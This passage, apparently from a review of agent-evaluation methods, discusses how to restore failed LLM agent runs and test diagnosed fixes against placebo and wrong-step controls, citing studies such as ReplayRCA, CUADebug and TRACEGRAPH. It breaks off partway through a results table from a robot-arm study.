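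Some corrections don't last. In BFCL, a benchmark in which agents handle a series of user requests, open-weight models with repair guidance corrected the error in 57 runs and later undid the correction in 10 of them. An experimenter who checked compliance only at the step after the fix would have counted all 57 as corrected.

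## Checking that the restored run matches the original

A restart tests a fix on the recorded failure only if the agent resumes in the same situation as before. Suppose the online shop's developers restore the refund run to just after the search at step 2, but the restored browser has lost the search results. The agent searches again, happens to find the current policy and grants the refund. The developers might credit their hint, although the agent found the right policy because the faulty restore made it repeat the search.

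### What has to be restored

| Part of the situation | How a restore could get it wrong in the shop |
|---|---|
| Files and databases | The order record still contains the refusal from step 4 |
| Message history | The agent no longer sees what it found at step 2 |
| Running programs | The browser has closed and the agent is logged out |
| Random number streams | The simulated payment service fails on different calls |
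| Outside websites | A courier's tracking page has changed since the original run |
| The agent's own model | The same prompt gets a different reply, or the provider has updated the model |

All these parts have to come from the same moment. Some coding-agent tools undo an agent's edits with the version-control program Git. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a faster way to save and restore an agent's whole working environment, points out that running programs then no longer match the files. Repeating the recorded actions can rebuild the missing state, but *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, warns that some actions have a second effect when repeated. For example, repeating a refund could pay the customer twice.

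Experimenters can also restrict the agent so that there is less to restore. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, forbids background programs. Everything that lasts from one turn to the next is then on disk, so a copy of the disk plus the message history is enough to restore the run. An agent that has to keep a server running can't work under this rule.

Even in a well-restored environment, the agent may not repeat its original actions. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) restarted coding runs partway through by repeating their recorded commands, and 99.99% of 11,702 commands returned the same success or error code as before. The model that produced each run then continued it from the recorded history, with its randomness setting at zero. One model departed from its original actions in more than 90% of these continuations. Another, which the server ran in a different compressed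 format, did so in about half.

Replies from models hosted by other companies are even harder to reproduce. According to Shah, they can vary because the calculation depends on how many requests the provider processes together. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one hosted model, none of four comparable replies matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled.

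### Exact replay and equal distributions

A claim about one particular path requires exact replay, meaning that the restored run repeats the original action by action when given the same random draws. Most closed-loop tests measure success rates instead, so the restored state only has to produce the same distribution of outcomes over many continuations as the original state would have.

For success rates, running each candidate fix several times is more useful than making a single run exactly repeatable. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, took failed runs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and tested many candidate replacement actions for each. The success rate of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B rose by 69 percentage points when they chose the action using one run per candidate with the randomness set to zero. It rose by 63 points with one ordinary run per candidate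 and by 82 with five.

### An unsaved position in a random stream

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots replay identically. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tool calls can fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script with access to the correct answers. Any difference between runs therefore had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states partway through tasks, restored them, and compared what followed with the uninterrupted live run.

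| Comparison | States that differed, 5% of tool calls failing | States that differed, 20% failing |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, against the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies, against one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy, against the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the stream position saved, against the live run | 0 | 0 |
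| Final outcome, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The cause was the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. A seed fixes the whole stream, but the snapshot did not record how much of it the live run had already used. Each restored copy therefore restarted the stream, so all five copies had the same tool failures, which often differed from those in the live run. The copies diverged from the live run about as often as two unrelated random sequences would (45% and 84% of states).

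Only a comparison with a separately executed run exposed this gap. Comparing snapshots detected all 45 small changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately made to saved fields, but even a more careful comparison could not have detected something the snapshot had never contained.

A check of final outcomes would also have missed the divergence, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. A language model might give up after an unexpected failure or switch to another tool, but the experiment did not test whether the divergence affects real agents.

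In a closed-loop test, five continuations from such a snapshot all get the same pattern of tool failures, so their results agree more than they should and their average reflects a single random draw. Experimenters can avoid this by giving each continuation its own seed and using the same set of seeds for the fix and the control.

### Checks that are too strict or too weak

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined how the choice of check affects which runs count as reproduced. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs without a model. With the settings they reconstructed for the original runs, 42 matched on printed output, database changes and the checker's verdict. When they also reset the random stream before every interaction, 68 matched.

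Most of this gap of 26 runs came from the expiry times of login tokens, which appeared in the printed output. The gap shrank to 4 when Liu and Lu ignored printed output, and to zero when they compared only verdicts. In those 4 runs, the verdict was the same although the phone app's database held different records.

A strict check can therefore exclude runs for trivial reasons, and it excludes some kinds of runs more often than others. With the reconstructed settings, only 1 of the 30 runs with repeated logins passed, while all 41 others did. No run that used several apps passed. An experimenter who kept only the matching runs would test fixes on simpler tasks. Liu and Lu did not test any repairs, so it is unknown whether excluding the other runs would change the ranking of attribution methods.

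Even the strict check missed a difference that could matter. Both reconstructions of one run passed it, but 20 logins produced 20 different tokens in the first and the same token every time in the second. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the earliest one. The change worked in the first reconstruction. In the second, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app rejected the change. A fix that relied on the early login could therefore succeed in one reconstruction and fail in the other.

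### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that a study blaming a failure on something in the agent's history should run the agent with that history changed and report a replay certificate. The certificate is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run, and it must reach a level the experimenters set in advance. To measure it, the experimenters need a control in which they restore the state, change nothing, and compare the continuation with the live run.

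A claim about one path requires a certificate showing exact replay. If the claim is about success rates, repeated restored and live runs must agree on a named measure within a stated margin. The experimenters should also show that their comparison would detect a real difference.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such certificate in the replay methods they reviewed, which included DoVer, *CausalFlow* and Shah's. Shah proposed reporting the share of actions that match on replay but gave no figure. Neither of the two measurements that Pakhomov and Nijkamp report applies the proposal itself to a language-model agent.

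In closed-loop tests, recorded failures are a misleading reference for success rates because developers selected them for failing. Suppose the shop's developers restore the refund runs perfectly, and the agent has a 50% chance of success from that point. About half of the restored runs would succeed, but none of the recorded ones did, so a perfect restore would appear to be off by 50 points. The reference should therefore be runs that nobody selected by outcome. Showing close agreement also takes many runs, because at a success rate near 50%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points for the difference in success rates needs about 770 runs in each group.

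### A corrected history in a damaged world

Even when the restore is accurate, a fix can create a situation that could not have occurred in a real run. Suppose the shop's agent emailed the customer to refuse a refund and then closed the request. The developers restore the run to a point after this and edit the history so that the agent appears to have read the current policy and approved the refund. But the request is still closed and the refusal is still in the customer's inbox, which would not be the case if the agent had approved the refund.

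If the developers correct the history but not the environment, the agent faces a combination that could not have arisen, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call off-support. The experiment then measures only how the displayed history affects an agent in an already damaged environment. To measure the full effect of the error, the developers would have to restart from a point before the error or correct both the history and the environment.

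The state an agent starts from can greatly affect whether it succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each stage began from correctly repaired code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

Restarting can also cause scoring errors. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Liao and Liang found that the default checker repeats the database changes from the prefix in its reference copy, so it can count an inherited error as correct. For instance, if the shop's agent had refunded the wrong amount before the restart, the reference database would contain the same wrong refund. They avoided this by scoring every continuation against the original task.

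### Predicting the outcome instead of running the agent

Some studies avoid restoring the environment by having a model predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* executed its repairs only on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. On its other three benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcomes, and these predictions account for 354 of the 555 reported repairs. One appendix lists GSM8K among the executed benchmarks, but the descriptions of the experiment contradict this.

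Reviewers manually checked 30 repairs on each of the two web benchmarks and agreed with most of the model's judgements. They confirmed 20 of the 22 clear cases on the question-answering set SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on the medical set MedBrowseComp. Counting the eight unclear SealQA cases as failures would lower its confirmation rate from 91% to 67%. Reviewers can check whether a predicted answer is right, but they can't establish that the agent would have reached it.

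The predictions may also be too favourable because the model writing the repairs saw the correct answer. In a smaller comparison on SealQA Hard, 63% of proposed repairs succeeded when the prompt contained the answer and 41% when it did not.

A predicted success is best treated as a reason to run the fix and shouldn't count towards a recovery rate. Liao and Liang tested how well a model chooses repairs by reading the log. On ALFWorld failures that a single action could help repair, choosing the action using the agent's own runs beat random choice by 75 points. A language model that read the log did 53 points worse than this, partly because the log did not show what closed containers held. When Liao and Liang supplied that information, the gap fell to 19 points. In a small grid world where everything was visible, the gap was only 6 points.

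Predictions from recorded runs can also be wrong. Gonuguntla used one model's complete run to predict what would happen if that model took over another model's task partway through. The predictions matched the real outcomes at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three real successes, and the two runs they predicted would succeed failed. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, because it would have been right in two of those five cases.

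A run that tests the fix with a different agent is also only a substitute for the original. On ALFWorld failures not selected for being repairable, repairs chosen from a larger model's runs improved the Qwen2.5-7B agent's results by 25 points less than repairs chosen from its own runs. When Liao and Liang trained the agent further and used the new version to choose repairs for the old one, the shortfall was 55 to 60 points, because the new version no longer needed help in many of the places where the old one did. A provider's update to the model between the original run and the restart could cause a similar mismatch.

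Executing only the next step takes less compute. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the prefix fixed, change the information the agent sees, and sample its next decision several times. This can show that a hint makes the shop's agent open the current policy, but not that the agent then grants the refund.

### Starting the fix and the control from the same copy

A test that only compares a fix with a control doesn't need to reproduce the original run exactly. If both start from the same restored copy, any flaw in the copy affects both, and the difference between their success rates is a valid estimate of the fix's effect in that copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept this. Connecting the result to the original failure still requires comparing the restored run with the live run.

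*RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents benefit from saving their work, starts both versions from a common state and repeats the comparisons that give unstable results. It does this because its snapshots omit running programs and it can't control the model's randomness.

A shared flaw can still change the size of a fix's measured effect. If the restored browser can't open the second search result in the shop, a fix that sends the agent there will appear useless, even though it would have worked in the original run. If the restore has logged the agent out, a hint to check the login will appear to repair a failure that had nothing to do with logging in.

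Random replay errors that affect both versions equally should mostly add noise. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains coding agents on comparisons between replayed runs, deliberately altered the output of some replayed steps. The trained agents solved 36.2% of test tasks with no steps altered, 35.6% with 5% altered and 34.8% with 10% altered. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small decline could be chance.

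If the fix and the control use separate copies, the experimenter also has to check that the copies match each other. Developers who run all the controls on Monday and all the fixes on Tuesday could also mistake an overnight change to a website for an effect of the fix. They can avoid this by alternating the two. Canale and Soulis could control conditions more closely because their retailer is a deterministic simulation. They check every replayed observation byte for byte before changing anything, and they restore the fix and control runs in the same way.

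## Replay with a placebo at the same step

In their benchmark ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis start the fix and the control from the same restored copy and make the control repeat the agent's original action. The online shop's developers would restore the refund run to just before step 3, then open the second search result in some continuations (the fix) and the first result again in the others (the control). After that step, the agent continues alone in both cases. Repeating the original action serves as a placebo because it involves the same restart as the fix but uses nothing from the diagnosis.

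### Causal repair

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between two success rates:

causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here, t is the step that the diagnosing model chose, a′ is its replacement action, and aₜ is the agent's original action. Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers k = 5 continuations. If the shop's agent granted the refund in all five continuations after opening the second result, and in one of five after opening the first again, the causal repair score would be +80 points. A replacement that makes success less likely has a negative score.

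The placebo's success rate reflects the agent's chance of recovering unaided from that step and any effect of the restart. Subtracting it from the suggested fix's success rate removes both from the score.

### One action and no message

The agents in ReplayRCA work in the back office of a simulated retailer, where they pay compensation, process product recalls and correct stock records. Traps in the tasks include outdated policies and customers who share a name. The diagnosing model receives the whole failed run and is told that it failed, but not why. It then names one step and one replacement action.

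The limit of one action stops the diagnosing model from carrying out the rest of the task itself, but the model could still put advice in the action's text. For example, it could enter "late delivery; now check the annual cap" as the reason for a refund, and the agent might follow it. The software therefore deletes free-text fields such as the reason, shortens others such as the body of an email, and never repeats free text in a tool's result.

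A single action can still contain part of the answer, such as a refund amount that the diagnosing model has worked out. Many fixes worked without giving away any of the answer. Actions that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged +41.1 points of causal repair, compared with +46.5 for actions that redid the faulty operation, although the two groups covered different failures.

The restriction makes failures with several independent errors hard to repair. Causal repair averaged +13.4 points for the 13 failures where the checker found three or more kinds of problem. It averaged +73.5 points for 12 failures with both a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, probably because a single oversight could cause both.

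The checker is a program that compares the final state with the expected one, including refunds to the cent and the required content of emails, so no language model has to judge whether a repair looks convincing. When Canale and Soulis tested the checker on 720 tasks, it accepted the correct solution to every one and rejected an agent that did nothing.

With five continuations per failure, each one moves that failure's success rate by 20 points, but five are enough for averages over many failures. Rescoring the models with three continuations changed their average scores by only 1.4 points, and using one changed them by 3.2.

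### Choosing failures that repeat

To find failures that tended to recur, Canale and Soulis began with 792 first attempts at the tasks, nearly all by four small models. They had the same model retry the task twice after each of 124 clear failures, and kept the failure if at least two of the three attempts failed. Since the first attempt had already failed, only one of the two retries had to fail. A model with a 50% chance of success on each retry would meet this condition 75% of the time.

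The next filter, which Canale and Soulis call calibration, was stricter. For each of the 78 remaining failures, they restarted the run at the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, repeated that action, and let the agent continue from there five times. They kept a failure only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded. A failure with a 50% chance of recovery would pass this filter only about 19% of the time. The 62 failures that passed had an average spontaneous recovery rate of 3.5%. If that average comes from the same continuations used to select them, the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

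Calibration makes the measurements more precise. With five continuations, the standard error of the placebo's success rate is about 8 points if the true rate is 3.5%, and 22 points if it is 50%. A low placebo rate also leaves more room for a good fix to raise the success rate.

But calibration excludes many intermittent failures that developers want to repair. If the shop's agent picked between the two search results at random, calibration would usually remove the failed refund from the pool, even though the outdated page would keep costing customers money.

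More capable agents may produce few failures that qualify for this test. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the four, made 210 attempts at compensation tasks in a follow-up experiment. Only three of its failures met the first condition, and none passed calibration, because 60% to 80% of their continuations succeeded. All 62 failures in the benchmark therefore come from the three weaker agents, including 41 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

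### Results for 13 models

Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to diagnose the 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking also depends on reasoning effort. The Claude models ran below their highest setting, and in a separate test the higher setting raised Claude Haiku 5.5 from +32.3 to +47.4.

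The table shows how much the placebo changes the scores of four models. The placebo column is the success rate after the fix, minus causal repair.

| Diagnosing model | Success after the fix | Success after the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | +51.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | 11.0% | +42.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 11.6% | +36.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | +42.9 |

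Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher success rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but it chose steps from which the agent recovered more often even with a placebo. Subtracting the placebo success rate puts Opus 5.5 ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

The earlier random-step restarts, in which 27.7% of continuations succeeded, served as a baseline and had a causal repair of −0.6 points. This value had to be near zero because the "fix" and the placebo are the same action at the same step. Its 95% interval, −2 to 0, is also too narrow for two separate sets of 310 random continuations. The software stores and reuses continuations, so the two sets were probably mostly the same runs. The informative result is the 27.7% success rate, which would have been credited to the diagnoses in a test without a placebo.

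Scoring by agreement on the location would have ranked the models differently. Canale and Soulis used the step that most of the other models chose in place of a human label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, in 87% of failures, but came eighth on causal repair. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.43. It would probably be higher with more failures, because the causal repair ranking is noisy. When Canale and Soulis split the failures randomly in half, the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.47. The location did seem to matter, since causal repair averaged +48.1 points when a model chose the majority's step and +30.5 when it chose another.

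Skill at diagnosing finished runs did not always carry over to intervening in live ones. On the same failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from +45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs to +30.6 points when it intervened in live ones.

### Why the placebo has to use the same step

The failed compensation task described earlier, in which the agent's email was incomplete, shows how much the restart point matters. The 13 models proposed these fixes:

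| Step | Replacement action | Models | Success after the fix | Success after the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |

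The change at step 42 replaced a correct refund with a wrong one that the agent could not reverse. In the placebo at that step, the agent paid the correct €2.66 again and then had to write a new email. In the placebo at step 43, the software sent the original, incomplete email again, so the agent could recover only by noticing the omission.

If Canale and Soulis had used the step-43 placebo for every diagnosis, the harmful refund would have scored −20 instead of −60. With the step-42 placebo, the best emails would have scored +40 instead of +80, and looking up the less useful order at step 34 would have scored −40 instead of +20. Some of the variation between placebos could be chance, since even 0 of 5 and 3 of 5 aren't significantly different. Running more continuations would reduce that uncertainty, but each diagnosis would still need a placebo at its own step.

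Calibration doesn't remove this problem. This failure had met the 20% limit when restarted at its first irreversible action, yet the placebo succeeded in 60% of continuations from step 42.

Across all the diagnoses, replays with the placebo succeeded 19% of the time when they started in the first quarter of a run, 2% to 9% of the time when they started later, and never when they started at the final step. The models mostly chose late steps, so their placebo replays succeeded only about 6.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.7% for restarts from random steps. Using the random restarts as the control would have lowered Grok 4.7's score from +51.3 to about +28.

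### What repeating the original action leaves uncontrolled

Causal repair compares the fix with a repeat of the original action, but an agent that chose again might not make the same mistake. In the compensation task, for example, the step-42 placebo let the agent write its email from scratch, and three of five continuations succeeded. A better email always worked, a gain of 40 points over that placebo. Its causal repair was +80 points because the step-43 placebo sent the defective email again.

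Repeating the original action shows how much better the replacement is than what the agent did. Letting the agent choose again shows how much the diagnosis adds to a plain restart, which is usually what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to pay for a diagnosis.

The placebo is especially weak at the final step. The agent ends a run by declaring the task complete, so repeating that action always reproduces the failure. Any other action keeps the run going and gives the agent another chance to notice what is missing. Even looking up an irrelevant document might sometimes lead to success, which would be attributed to the diagnosis under causal repair. A control could insert such a harmless action to measure how often this happens.

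The last step was still generally a poor choice, although always naming it scores well on some label benchmarks. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to act at the final step but could choose any action, its causal repair was +28.1 points, compared with +45.2 when it could also choose the step. Since the placebo never succeeds at the final step, the lower score comes entirely from fewer successful fixes. Models that chose the final step themselves did much better, with 90% of continuations succeeding, but they mostly chose it when the run was missing only one action at the end.

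### Applying the repair at the wrong step

A placebo at the same step holds the location constant, so it can't show whether the location mattered. A wrong-step control tests this by applying a repair at a different step from the diagnosed one. If a hint about page dates helped the shop's agent as much at step 1 as at step 3, identifying step 3 would not have made the hint more useful.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to improve the diagnosis itself. The method names a suspect step, applies a repair written for that diagnosis, and reruns the agent. If the rerun succeeds, the method uses that as evidence when choosing its final diagnosis, so a lucky success could make a wrong diagnosis look better supported. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model, but this accuracy measures whether it found the right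 step, not how often its repairs worked.

REFLECT has both placebo and wrong-step controls, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its repaired runs used a temperature (the model's randomness setting) of 0, while the controls used 0.2. Any difference in success could therefore come partly from the temperature difference. The direction of the error is hard to predict, since more randomness can lead an agent to abandon either a bad approach or a good one.

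A wrong-step control also needs its own placebo, because a restart from an early step can succeed without any repair. The fair comparison is between the repair's gains over the placebo at each step, not between raw success rates.

The wrong location should also be one where a change could plausibly help. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) tested fault location in code repair against placebo locations. According to *Fresh Beats Focused* (2026), an article about the study, some placebos at first fell in docstrings, the explanatory text inside a program. Rewriting a docstring rarely changes what a program does, so the control was too easy to beat until the experimenter corrected it. A greeting to the customer would be a similarly weak placebo in an agent's run.

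### A diagnostic note and a higher temperature

In *TRACEGRAPH*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a diagnostic note with a higher temperature, a change that carries no information about the failure. They first pooled thousands of recorded runs by five models and grouped similar steps within each task. They called a group a "trap" if most of the runs that passed through it had failed. A detector then monitored new runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and flagged a run when the agent was about to edit or submit code in circumstances that resembled a trap.

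At each flagged point, the experimenters saved the agent's workspace and conversation, then continued the run in three ways. Three models produced 616 flagged runs:

| Continuation | Tasks solved | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, temperature 0.6 | 249 (40.4%) | |
| Temperature raised to 0.9 | 268 (43.5%) | +3.1 (+0.3 to +5.9) |
| Diagnostic note, temperature 0.6 | 264 (42.9%) | +2.4 (−0.6 to +5.5) |

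The two changes helped about equally, with a difference of four tasks. One-sided tests for improvement gave p-values of 0.016 for temperature and 0.064 for the note. Two-sided tests would roughly double these, so the evidence that the note helped at all is weak. Unlike most closed-loop tests, this one included runs that would have succeeded anyway, so the gains are net of any harm to those runs.

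A gain of this size can evidently occur without any diagnosis. The higher temperature may have made the agents less likely to continue with a failing approach. In one task from the Python library xarray, GLM-5.1 submitted no patch when its run continued unchanged, but produced the same one-line fix with either the note or the higher temperature. If the note had been compared only with the unchanged run, its content would have appeared to be responsible for the fix.

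The note may have done more than disturb the agent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained 4.7 points from the note and 1.4 from the higher temperature, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained more from the higher temperature than from the note. If this pattern is real, the note helped Qwen in a way that extra randomness didn't. But each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points, so the pattern could be due to chance.

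Some evidence also suggests that agents act on the note's content, whether that helps or hurts. In one task from the web framework Django, GLM-5.1 solved the problem when its run continued unchanged and when the temperature was higher. When given the note, it focused on the one example it could see, and its patch broke three tests that had previously passed.

The note did several things that could each have helped. It interrupted the agent, listed the last command, the last error and the files involved, and added one of six ready-made descriptions of a trap. It then told the agent to reread the error, make one small change and run a narrow test, which is sound advice for almost any coding task. Nian and colleagues didn't test a content-free note, so the experiment can't show which part mattered.

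A similar problem arises when developers edit an agent's standing instructions. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for supercomputer users, tested a prompt change meant to stop it from asking unnecessary follow-up questions. The assistant's answers to a control set of questions also changed. The paper concludes that only a placebo prompt could separate the effect of the new instruction from the effect of editing the prompt at all.

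A placebo for a diagnostic note could keep the note's length and general advice but replace its trap description with one from an unrelated run. If the agent solved more tasks with the real note than with the placebo, the improvement would be due to the description. Adding the same notes at random, unflagged points would show whether the detector had found places where a note was especially useful. All conditions should run at the same temperature from the same saved states.

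## Separating the location, the explanation and the supplied solution

When a diagnosis helps the online shop's agent grant the refund, the help could come from the location of the failure, its cause, the suggested remedy, or a fact the agent never found, such as the current sixty-day limit. These are not equally useful to the developers, because a tool that supplies the sixty-day limit has done part of the task itself, and it can do so only if it has access to the right policy.

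### A grid of conditions

To find out which part of a diagnosis helps, an experimenter has to vary the parts separately. In the shop, this would take eight conditions:

| Note to the agent | Restart at step 3 (right) | Restart at step 1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue carefully" | Location only | No part of the diagnosis |
| "The policy page was outdated" | Location and cause | Cause only |
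| "Open the second search result" | Location and remedy | Remedy only |
| Both sentences | Full diagnosis | Cause and remedy |

The top row serves as each column's control, because an agent restarted earlier has more chances to recover by luck. It would also be worth testing a note that gives a plausible but false cause, and one that states the missing fact ("customers have sixty days").

Adding the parts one at a time takes fewer runs but can mislead. Suppose the agent grants the refund in 50% of restarts at step 3 with the content-free note, and in 90% with the cause, the remedy or both. An experimenter would credit whichever part was added first with 40 points and the other with none, and would need the full grid to see that either is enough.

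*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) uses a small grid of this kind to study how agents react to error messages from tools. It varies where the message appears in the conversation and whether the agent gets one sentence of guidance. The design doesn't fully separate its factors, because moving the message also removes the failed exchange from the agent's history.

No study discussed here tests every combination in the grid for diagnoses. The SymTrace experiment changed the location and the guidance together, and Yang and colleagues varied only how detailed the hint was. Several other experiments test some of the combinations.

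### Knowing where the error is

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested how much knowing an error's location helps an agent. They collected 619 failures by six agents on long desktop tasks, most of which involved several applications. They restored each run to points between 0 and 25 steps after the error, which gave 2,250 states. From each state, the agent continued once under each of three conditions: with no hint, with a warning that an error had occurred, and with the error's step, application and type.

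The three strongest agents completed the task from 18.0% of their states without a hint, 24.3% with the warning and 36.8% with the location. The location hint also included the type of fault, which is already part of an explanation, so the last figure slightly overstates the effect of location alone.

The benefit depended on the kind of error. When restarted immediately after the error, agents recovered from 33 slips, such as a wrong click, under every condition. They never recovered from a planning error without a hint. Giving agents the location led to 23 more recoveries than giving them the warning, and 19 of those were from planning errors.

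On tasks that crossed applications, the location hint helped mostly by sending agents back to the right place. Agents returned to the application where the error began in 33% of runs without a hint, 39% with the warning and 93% with the location. In all three conditions, only about a tenth of the runs that returned there recovered. Hu and colleagues conclude that the hint did not make the repair itself easier. That may be right, but the runs that returned without help were probably easier cases, so the hint could have made repair somewhat easier even though the recovery rates were similar.

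Exact locations can also be of limited use in software repair. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tests whether agents can find and fix bugs without bug reports. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 19.2% of the bugs when the prompt listed the exact lines that the real fixes had changed, and 75.3% when it had the original bug reports. *SWE-sweep* attributes the jump to the difficulty of identifying and locating bugs. The low score with exact lines suggests that identifying what the code does wrong matters more than finding where. A bug report usually describes the wrong behaviour, and often what should happen instead.

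### CUADebug and the oracle ceiling

An oracle diagnosis, written by human experts, gives an estimate of how much a good diagnosis could achieve. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared oracle diagnoses with machine diagnoses on 144 failed runs of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks such as making a chart in a spreadsheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed each run by choosing which steps to inspect and comparing the screenshots before and after each one. It then reported a step, a type of error, the evidence and a correction. One version could also look up records of earlier diagnoses, which the paper calls memory.

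There were two kinds of rerun. In the single restart, the agent resumed one step before the error. In the continual restart, it continued from step 51, where the failed run had ended.

| What the agent received | Recovered, single restart | Recovered, continual restart |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the failed run | 20 (13.89%) | 18 (12.50%) |
| The record and a request to diagnose itself | 22 (15.28%) | 20 (13.89%) |
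| Machine diagnosis | 41 (28.47%) | 31 (21.53%) |
| Machine diagnosis with memory | 43 (29.86%) | 37 (25.69%) |
| Oracle diagnosis | 46 (31.94%) | 42 (29.17%) |

In the single restart, only the machine diagnosis without memory restarted at the step it had chosen itself. All the other conditions restarted at the step that human annotators had labelled, which gave them part of the answer. The 29.86% with memory is therefore not what a developer without human labels would get. The effect of memory can't be isolated from this result either, because the restart point also changed. The continual restart is a cleaner test of memory because every condition began from the same state, and there memory added six recoveries.

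The control also restarted at the labelled step, so the oracle's gain over it excludes the benefit of restarting in the right place. That gain was 26 runs, or 18 percentage points. The machine diagnosis gained 21 runs over the same control, 81% of the oracle's gain. In the continual restart, its share was 54%, or 79% with memory. These shares are very uncertain. The single-restart gap between machine and oracle was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +14 if we treat the two as separate samples.

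The near-oracle recovery is surprising because the diagnoses usually named a different step than the annotators did. Across three diagnosing models and two methods, the diagnoses matched the annotators' exact step in 20.8% to 29.2% of these runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the inspection tool reached 29.2%, and came within two steps of the label in 47.9% of runs. Even these figures may be too high, because the annotators could see the machine's proposal while they worked.

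Near misses may explain part of the recovery, since a restart two steps early can still avoid the error. But the guided runs also had several advantages unrelated to the location or cause:

- **Help with seeing the screen.** After every action, guided agents received a description of the screen, its text, and predicted coordinates for the next click. In 36 of the 144 failures, the annotators had blamed a misread screen or a badly executed action such as clicking the wrong target.
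- **General advice.** The guided prompt included reminders to save changes and to check that the final state satisfied the task.
- **Answers contained in the label.** In 19 failures, the task was impossible and the agent should have reported this. A diagnosis of "infeasible task" supplies the whole solution.

The 19 runs in the last group could alone account for most of the 21-run gain from the machine diagnosis, but the paper doesn't report how many of them recovered. A fairer comparison would give every condition the same visual help and general advice, and report the impossible tasks separately.

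Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the agent corrected the original error, but one of their definitions appears to be wrong. They give two counts for each condition, defined as errors corrected with a new critical error appearing, and errors corrected without one. The first count equals the number of solved tasks in nine of the ten conditions, and in the tenth it is 40, while 41 tasks were solved. New critical errors are unlikely to have appeared in exactly as many runs as succeeded, so the two labels may have been swapped. If so, the totals of the two counts are still usable, and the agent corrected the original error in 31 single restarts without a diagnosis, 65 with the machine diagnosis and 75 with the oracle.

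An oracle diagnosis is not an upper limit, because a different correction might work better for the agent than the one an expert chose. It also cannot repair every failure. The annotators attributed ten of the 144 failures to faults in the benchmark, such as an ambiguous task or a wrong reference answer.

### Adding a remedy to the explanation

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the cause from the remedy. Its agents control a simulated robot arm in tasks that contain a hidden trap. In one task, the agent must put two blue cubes in a box with an almost invisible lid.

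For eight of these tasks, Xie and colleagues had a fresh agent retry each model's own failed first attempts, given the record of the failure and one of four levels of feedback. Each level included everything in the levels before it. They repeated the experiment once, so each failure had two retries at every level.

| Feedback | Claude Opus 5.5 (15 failures) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (18) | GPT-6 Astra (14) | All retries |
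|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43.3% | 27.8% | 28.6% | 31 of 94 |
| Measured error, such as distance from the target | 53.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 39 of 94 |
| Hidden cause | 93.3% | 61.1% | 71.4% | 70 of 94 |
| Verified repair | 83.3% | 58.3% | 85.7% | 70 of 94 |

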